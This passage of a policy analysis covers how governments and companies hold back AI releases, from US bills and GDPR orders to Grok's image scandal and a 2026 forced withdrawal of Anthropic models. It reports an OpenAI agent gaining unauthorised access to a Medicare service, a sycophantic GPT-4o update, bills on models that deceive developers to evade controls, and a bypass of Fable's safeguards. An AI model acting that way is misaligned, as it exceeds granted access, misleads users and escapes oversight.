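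The White House finished its framework by the August 1 deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but has not published it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. According to the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the government quickly handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The pages confirm that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took part in the discussions, but little else. Marcus adds that Protect Democracy is continuing the case and expected to agree a timetable for further documents.

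Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't judge whether the scheme makes decisions fairly. They don't know what finding leads officials to object, whether an objection expires, or what a developer has to do to satisfy the officials. The government could publish the deadlines and the complaints procedure even if the test questions have to stay secret.

### The states: disclosure and audits

Three large states regulate frontier developers, but none requires them to get permission before a release. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and requires them to report such incidents within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026),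 the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes furthest. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can report that a developer is ignoring its own framework but can't delay the release of the developer's next model.

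Disclosure laws can restrict releases indirectly. In California, a developer that breaks its own published framework is liable for a penalty, so a promise not to launch a model above some level of danger becomes enforceable. But developers write these promises themselves, and may make them vaguer if they expect to be held to them. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have set a standard in law by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even then, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general would have sued afterwards.

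### Britain and Australia

Britain tests frontier models on a voluntary basis. Its existing rules are general laws on subjects such as data protection, product safety and online safety. In September a government spokesperson warned that these rules might not remain adequate as AI improves. *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) took the warning as a sign that more rules might follow.

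On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. He was speaking to the BBC after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and the intelligence service MI6. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) and *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) both report his main argument, which is that the companies that matter are in the United States and China, and a British law might lead them to keep their newest models out of Britain. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

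Reynolds argues persuasively that if Britain held back a model skilled at breaking into networks, attackers abroad could still use it against British hospitals, whose own security staff would have to do without it. The argument is much weaker for the companion persona, because a British teenager who can't open the app is protected from it whatever other countries do. Reynolds's position also leaves AISI dependent on developers' voluntary cooperation, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI.

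Australia has drawn the opposite conclusion, although it is a smaller market than Britain. On November 10 its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new regulator to enforce them (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics service of Medicare, the public health insurer. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that the proposal would require frontier developers to assess risks, report incidents, secure their models during development and deployment, disclose their safety frameworks and have a third party evaluate their models.

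A developer required to commission an evaluation could receive a bad result and launch anyway, unless the law lets the regulator stop it. Australia's bill will have to settle whether the regulator has that power. The government has set no date for introducing a bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The six planned duties come with "significant penalties", which may deter a developer from launching a model that has failed its evaluation. Reynolds and Albanese have in effect set up a test of the British argument, since Reynolds will have been right about leverage if developers withhold their models from Australia once the duties apply.

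### What the American bills would change

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the federal government more power. The proposals differ mainly in what has to happen before the government can use it.

Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee's chairman) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have discussed the most direct version, a draft that would let the US government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) attributes these terms to Senate aides and others close to the talks. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand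 proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The senators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wants scientists at the national laboratories to run them. In mid-September, Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that no text had appeared. Everett and Gold (2026), who spoke to Cruz and Klobuchar for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

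The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on July 23 with cosponsors from both parties. It relies more on information from developers than on government permission. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), large developers would have to publish details of their models, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. The government could issue emergency orders only in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines as one that is present or impending.

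The bill gives the government much more power to collect warnings than to act on them. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours if someone stole a model's weights, if the developer lost control of a model, or if a model deceived its developer to get around its controls, even if nobody was harmed. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, observes that the government could act only on large events. Commerce Department officials might receive three alarming reports about a model in a month and have no power to delay its launch.

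The auditors' standard is also odd for a bill about catastrophe. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which requires an estimate of the probability of disaster, and nobody has that estimate. An auditor paid by the developer could defend almost any answer. The drafters seem to have seen part of the problem, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, to report every year on whether the audit industry is still independent.

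The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals with withdrawal. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or lesser limits in emergencies such as a loss of control. The penalties would be up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to defy an order for quite some time, and the fine would be a stronger deterrent if the company also feared action by a court.

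Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part, though they would not have to pass the tests. The Hawaii bill similarly required a company to file proof of safety that nobody had to accept, but under the Senate bill the government would do the testing. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

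In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This wait would apply inside the company and before any launch, where much of the danger arose in 2026. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic can afford evaluators and a three-month wait more easily than a small competitor can, which is a reason to examine the details but does not make the timing of the wait wrong.

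| Proposal | Could the government block a release? | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft | Yes | When it judges an advanced model unsafe | Talks stalled in late September, with no agreed bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Not routinely, though it could issue emergency orders | When a catastrophic risk is present or impending | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | It could order a shutdown | In an emergency such as loss of control | Introduced in July 2026 |
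| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Only if the developer avoids testing | Before release of any model above 10^26 operations | Introduced in September 2025, with its sponsors seeking a vote a year later |
| Amodei's plan | It could block training, and internal use would wait | Before risky training, or before a much stronger model helps to build another | A published outline |

None of these bills had become law by early December. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills it hasn't passed will lapse then, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

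States could lose some of their powers in exchange. The Senate draft would stop them from enforcing laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps someone design a biological weapon. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year limit on state laws in an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act. The country gains more than it loses if Congress creates a real power to block releases, because no state has one. But if Congress creates only an emergency power and cancels the state audits, regulators will know less about the models they may have to stop.

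All five proposals concern catastrophes, and a persona that makes teenagers lonelier would not qualify under any of them.

### Free speech

American law is especially strict about prior restraint, which means stopping speech before anyone hears it. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court ruled that such a censor must go to court promptly and prove there that the film lacks constitutional protection, and that it may hold the film back only briefly in the meantime. The Senate draft, as Rozen describes it, would leave the company to challenge the block. If a court treated an AI model like a film, it would probably find this unconstitutional. The drafters could fix the problem by making the government apply to a judge first.

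Whether a model is like a film depends partly on why the government objects to it. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system that ignores the content of speech needs only clear standards and effective court review, not all the safeguards that Freedman requires for film censorship. A rule against models that can break into a power grid is about what they do, but a rule against unpatriotic answers would restrict what models say, and would rightly fail.

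Among AI releases, the publication of open weights has the strongest claim to count as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to export the source code of encryption software, since programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Weights are further from ordinary speech than either program, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads and that people download to run.

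The companion persona raises the opposite problem, because its harm comes from its words. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors with studies that showed a correlation with aggression but not causation. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, holding that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and so "ambiguous proof will not suffice". This is nearly the reverse of the precautionary principle. If the same rule applies to chatbots, a regulator could not hold back the persona because of one worrying study.

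The First Amendment may not protect a chatbot's output. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death, declined to accept at that early stage that the output was speech. Until higher courts decide, a cautious American regulator would avoid rules about what the persona may say and would instead regulate features such as age checks, memory and late-night messages, which are also easier to inspect.

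### Abuse of the power to wait

A government that can delay a company's most valuable product can use that power to reward or punish the company. Officials might clear a friendly company's model in a week and find reasons to delay a critic's for two months. In a fast-moving market, that delay may cost more than any fine. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the lawsuit over the framework, told Marcus that secret terms known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

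This objection, which opponents of regulation make to new laws, is stronger against the present American arrangement. If officials telephone a company and ask it to wait, they have issued no order, so the company has nothing to challenge in court. It could argue that officials coerced it, which the Supreme Court forbade in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) when the aim is to suppress speech, but it would have to prove the threat and then go on doing business with the officials it had sued. A statute would make refusal illegal, which is a real loss of freedom for a developer willing to say no. For a developer that depends on federal contracts and export licences, a law with published criteria would probably leave officials less discretion than they have now.

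The pending proposals contain some useful protections. The Senate draft provides for a federal court. The Kill Switch Act would require the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define in advance which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, making it harder for officials to invent an emergency for one company. The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers. But the agencies in all three bills answer to the president, and a court can review their decisions only if the judge sees the evidence. American judges already read classified material in espionage and surveillance cases, so secrecy is a poor reason to exclude them.

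A short expiry date on holds probably does the most good. If a hold lapses after 30 days unless a judge extends it, a mistaken or malicious order delays the company by a month, and the government has to justify any longer hold to someone independent of it. Open weights need one exception, because if the hold lapses before the judge rules, the developer can publish the weights and no later ruling can recall them. The judge should therefore be able to extend the hold by a few days without deciding the case.

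## Consumer features that regulators have held back

European regulators used data protection law to stop chatbots before the EU had an AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and lets national authorities temporarily ban that use. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so an order about data can shut down the whole product.

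### Replika and ChatGPT in Italy

Replika, an app from the American company Luka, gives each user a virtual friend. On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned Luka from processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. The Garante had found that unsuitable replies put children and emotionally vulnerable people at risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued provisional order banning Luka/Replika from processing Italian users' data*. It relied on press reports, its own checks of the app and complaints about sexual content in app store reviews, and had no study of what happened to users. But it could easily establish that Luka did nothing to check users' ages, even though the company said it excluded minors.

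The Garante suspended the ban on June 22, after 20 weeks, on condition that Luka introduced age checks and improved its privacy information. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, says the Garante fined Luka because, until the day of the ban, the company had identified no legal basis for using the data and had an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks. The new checks still had gaps. Digital Policy Alert notes that users could avoid the cooling-off period by opening a private browser window. Garante privacy's *AI*, the regulator's own announcement, reports that a court challenge to the fine was pending and that the Garante had opened a second inquiry, into how Luka trained the model.

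None of these findings shows whether Replika's replies hurt anyone, although the regulator imposed the ban because it feared they would. Age checks may keep children out, but they don't protect emotionally vulnerable adults.

The Garante issued its order against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, four months after the launch. Ten days earlier, as PPC Land recounts, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that nothing kept out children under 13. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service on April 28. In the meantime, it explained more clearly how it used data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and began asking Italians to confirm their age, but the model's answers stayed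 much the same.

The Garante's fine against OpenAI was less successful than its ban. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante fined the company €15 million in late 2024 for training without an adequate legal basis and for telling users too little. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026. According to *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the court found that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, so it did not examine the alleged violations. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the ban, but it had one in Ireland by the time of the fine, and under the GDPR the authority in the country of a company's main EU base leads on cross-border cases.

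Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This summary omits Luka's fine and measures the GDPR's effect only by penalties. The emergency order led OpenAI to make changes within a month, three years before the court ruled on its fine.

### Bard and Meta AI in Ireland

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) often leads on data protection for the whole EU. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU in mid-June. The DPC said it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, the written analysis that the GDPR requires before a company uses personal data in a risky way. Google postponed the launch to July 13.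 By then it had added explanations and privacy controls, and it promised the DPC a further report after three months.

The DPC asked for a document that the law already required but issued no order, and Google chose to delay Bard's European launch by about a month. Of the cases here, this is the closest to precaution as its supporters describe it, because the regulator stepped in before the launch. But the document was about data, so an official could have approved it without knowing how Bard would answer a suicidal teenager.

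Meta's delay was longer. In June 2024 it was about to start training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, the DPC asked Meta to pause, and Meta agreed on June 14. Meta said it couldn't launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being, because the product would be second-rate without local data. Meta released it there nine months later, in March 2025, with text chat only and without training on European users' data. Meta began that training in May 2025, after giving people more notice and a simpler objection form.

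The DPC had asked Meta to stop using the posts, not to withhold the assistant. Meta eventually launched the assistant without the posts, which suggests that it could have offered a similar product sooner, so part of the nine-month delay was a commercial choice.

### Grok's image editor

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a photograph and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. By their conservative estimate, 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes had hosted 43,000 videos at its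 peak.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were more than three million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them of children. It found 101 such images of children in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so some of these images may have been legal. Neither problem changes the conclusion that a great many children were affected.

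Fortune (2026) reports that Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X on January 3 and to xAI on January 8, and found the replies "insufficient to prevent harm". On January 10, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines announced a ban on January 15. Trajano (2026) points out that all three governments had blocked pornography or gambling sites before, so they had laws and technical tools ready. They said from the start that they would restore access once xAI and X improved their safeguards.

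Malaysia lifted its block in late January, after confirming that X had added safeguards. Indonesia lifted its own on February 1, after 22 days, based on a letter in which X described its measures, according to Bloomberg's *Indonesia permits Elon Musk’s Grok to resume service after ban* (2026). Marketing-Interactive reports that the Indonesian government promised to keep checking whether those measures worked and to reimpose the ban if they didn't.

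The blocks came too late to prevent most of the damage. X had already limited image creation to paying users on January 8, which sharply cut the number of images. The following week it stopped Grok's account from putting real people into bikinis. The blocks may have helped prompt the second change, but Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation the same week, and nobody can separate the two effects. Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual images in private. Reuters later found that Grok would produce sexualised images even when the user said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

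X had legal duties to consider such dangers before it launched the feature. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a very large platform must send the European Commission a risk assessment before it deploys a function with a critical impact on its risks. On January 26, the Commission announced a formal investigation into, among other things, whether X had done so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Britain's Online Safety Act also requires a new assessment before a significant change to a service. The DPC's inquiry into X covers the GDPR's duty to carry out an impact assessment,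 according to JURIST's *Ireland opens investigation into X’s Grok images* (2026).

Under all three laws, the company does its own assessment and may launch without waiting for the regulator to respond. The DPC delayed Bard because it asked for the assessment in time and Google was willing to wait. If a company never sends its assessment, the regulator has nothing to object to.

The investigations have also been slow. By early December, neither the Commission nor Ofcom had reached a decision. Ofcom tested Grok from its own accounts in February and March (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*), and in October it narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content. Ofcom can't investigate how the separate Grok app creates illegal images, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers what users share with one another or find by searching (Ofcom,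 *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act*, 2026).

Ofcom also has no power to stop a site quickly. It has to ask a court to block the site, and can do so only while the site is still breaking its duties. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggests letting courts issue pre-emptive orders and letting Ofcom itself require urgent interim action (Griffiths, 2026). Griffiths also reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines under the Act, worth over £7 million, and that companies had paid £135,000, less than 2%. Most of the fines went to small foreign sites, and Griffiths expects big companies to pay more reliably.

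Offlimits, a Dutch charity that works on online sexual abuse, got a binding order faster than either regulator. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On March 26 the Amsterdam District Court banned Grok from generating nonconsensual undressed images of people living in the Netherlands. It also banned X from offering Grok on its platform as long as people could use it to make illegal images. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives.

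The EU has since banned such tools. The ban, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It covers systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images and people who use systems for that purpose. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, it also covers systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures against such use. An authority can therefore act against an image editor that lacks safeguards before anyone has become a victim.

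Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new provisions when it hasn't enforced the old ones. She is right that a ban needs an enforcer. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports a warning from 81 members of the European Parliament that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. But the new rule should be easier to apply. An inspector can test an image editor's safeguards in an afternoon, whereas the Commission has spent ten months examining whether X assessed its risks properly.

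### Companion chatbots for minors

American regulators have no general privacy law like the GDPR. The federal law on children's data requires parental consent only for those under 13, so it doesn't cover a 14-year-old who uses a companion persona. The main pressure on companies has come from lawsuits and the press.

Character.AI let users talk for hours with invented characters. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had used it heavily died by suicide, and his mother sued the company that October. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered it and six other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots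 for effects on children. On October 28 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

The feature had then been public for about three years. Luka's removal of erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023 suggests how users may react to an abrupt change. Many wrote online that their companion had become someone else. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied the reaction and found people mourning the loss. Those users were adults, and the researchers could not follow their health, but the finding supports winding a companion down over four weeks instead of switching it off overnight.

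State laws mostly regulate how an AI companion behaves once it is on sale. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, adds protections for users the operator knows are minors: reminders every three hours to take a break, and measures to prevent sexually explicit images. It also lets injured users sue. Neither law requires anyone outside the company to examine a companion before launch.

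California's Assembly Bill 1064 would have gone much further, barring companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other dangers. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, on the day he signed Senate Bill 243, and said that it might amount to a total ban on such products for minors. He had a point, since no amount of testing could show that a chatbot met that standard. Companies could have met a bill that set a maximum failure rate in conversations about suicide.

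### Voice cloning and a flattering update

Companies sometimes hold back a feature even when no law requires it. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and gave it to a small group of partners. The partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and OpenAI watermarked the audio. The company wanted to see how people would use the tool before deciding on a wider release. It also urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers. A year later it still hadn't released the tool to the public.

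This was a staged release, which OpenAI could extend for as long as it liked without justifying itself to anyone. It gave the public only limited protection, because other companies were already selling voice cloning. Two months before OpenAI's announcement, voters in New Hampshire had received calls imitating President Biden's voice. A regulator could have applied OpenAI's conditions to every seller.

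In April 2025 OpenAI made the opposite mistake by releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The usual tests before launch looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and relied on the favourable test and trial results.

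A regulator would probably have missed the problem too. The update did not add a new function, such as voice cloning, or open ChatGPT to a new group of users, so a rule requiring review of listed functions would not have covered it. If the regulator had reviewed the update anyway, it would have seen the same good results that OpenAI saw.

Anyone who looked for the change could easily have detected it. Suppose reviewers gave both versions 500 foolish plans, and the old version praised 10% of them and the new one 20%. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Researchers had been publishing tests for flattery since 2023, so a regulator with a broad set of standard tests might have had one. Even without such a test, a simpler rule might have worked, requiring the company to hand over its testers' written doubts and explain why it overruled them. OpenAI has since said that it will let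 such concerns block a launch even when the measurements look good.

However, reviewing every update for a month would have delayed many harmless improvements to prevent the model from flattering users for a few days. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and users complained loudly. Neither would help if users enjoyed a fault and didn't report it.

### Acting after the harm, with a law about something else

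| Feature | Who held it back | Already in public use there? | Length of hold | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Italy's data protection authority, by order | Yes | 20 weeks | Age checks and privacy information |
| ChatGPT | Italy's data protection authority, by order | Yes | 4 weeks | Age confirmation, and a way to object to training |
| Bard | Ireland's data protection authority, by asking for documents | No | About a month | Privacy controls and information |
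| Meta AI | Meta, after an Irish request about its training data | No | 9 months | No European users' data in training at first |
| Grok | Indonesia's communications ministry, by blocking it | Yes | 22 days | Limits on editing photographs, and written assurances |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat | The company, under pressure | Yes, for about 3 years | No end date, for minors | Minors lost the feature |
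| Voice Engine | OpenAI | No | More than a year | Access for a few partners, with conditions |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Yes, for a few days | Withdrawn | New tests for flattery |

Of the five cases in which a public authority intervened, only Bard and Meta AI had not yet reached the public concerned, and in both the authority's questions were about data. When officials were worried about what a chatbot might say or draw, they acted after people had started using it. The true share of early interventions may be higher, because these are famous cases, and a company that quietly drops a feature after a call from a regulator leaves no public record.

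Data protection authorities can act early because the GDPR makes companies document risky uses of data in advance. The law suits some dangers better than others. It fits the Grok case well, because a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data and the wrong was using it without consent. It fits the Replika case badly, because the missing age check was the only violation the Garante could prove that had much to do with its fears for users' emotional health.

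When regulators use one law as a substitute for another, they can wrongly allow a product or wrongly block it. A company that corrects its paperwork may release a harmful companion chatbot, and the privacy authority has no power to prevent it. A dispute over training data may also keep a harmless assistant off the market. An authority that could cite the danger itself would have to produce evidence of it, and Luka could then have disputed whether Replika's replies harmed anyone.

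### What Europeans missed

Critics of European regulation can point to many AI products that reached the EU late. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to Americans and Britons in July 2023 and to people in the EU in May 2024. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, reached Germany ten months after the United States. Apple's AI features for the iPhone took five months to reach the EU, and OpenAI's video generator Sora took almost three.

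The list does not show that precaution caused the delays. Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which is about competition. British users also had to wait for Sora, although Britain is outside the EU. Companies sometimes launch late in places where they lack translations or staff. They also have an interest in blaming the rules, since annoyed customers may press politicians to relax them.

The best evidence on what people lose when regulators hold back an AI product comes from Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose. In another study, of over 36,000 programmers, the same economists found that less experienced Italians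 briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Both studies concern programmers, who are unusually good at evading a block, so the results may understate what other people lost.

A late launch also gives a company time to fix mistakes found in other countries, an advantage that critics tend to leave out. When AI Overviews appeared in the United States in May 2024, its answers included advice to put glue on pizza. Google had dealt with the worst of these mistakes before Germans got the feature. Europeans benefited because Americans had tried the product first, and if every country had waited, the first users would have met the same mistakes.

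## The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models because officials feared a serious harm that nobody had proved. They acted without a statute on AI releases, a published standard or an agreed procedure. By contrast, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, it relied on a law that OpenAI could have read beforehand.

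### From selected partners to a public launch

In April, Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, to 12 technology and financial companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American software companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies.

The announcement caught the White House unprepared. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which developers would release such models only once they had been "proven safe. Just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines before companies may sell them, so Hassett was describing approval regulation with the burden of proof on the developer. By that evening the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles,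 had backed away from the idea. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, thinks the comparison was a stretch, because the FDA deals with stable, well-understood products, whereas AI systems can behave differently in use than in tests. The president asked only for voluntary cooperation in the order he signed on June 2.

Meanwhile, security officials were losing confidence in Anthropic. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next launch, according to a Washington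 Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks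 would probably turn up.

### Ninety minutes' notice

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a host of its models, was testing Fable that week when its researchers found a way to bypass some of the safeguards. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

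A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026).

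US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It had done so by about 10 p.m., less than four days after Fable's public release.

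### Two accounts of the same Friday

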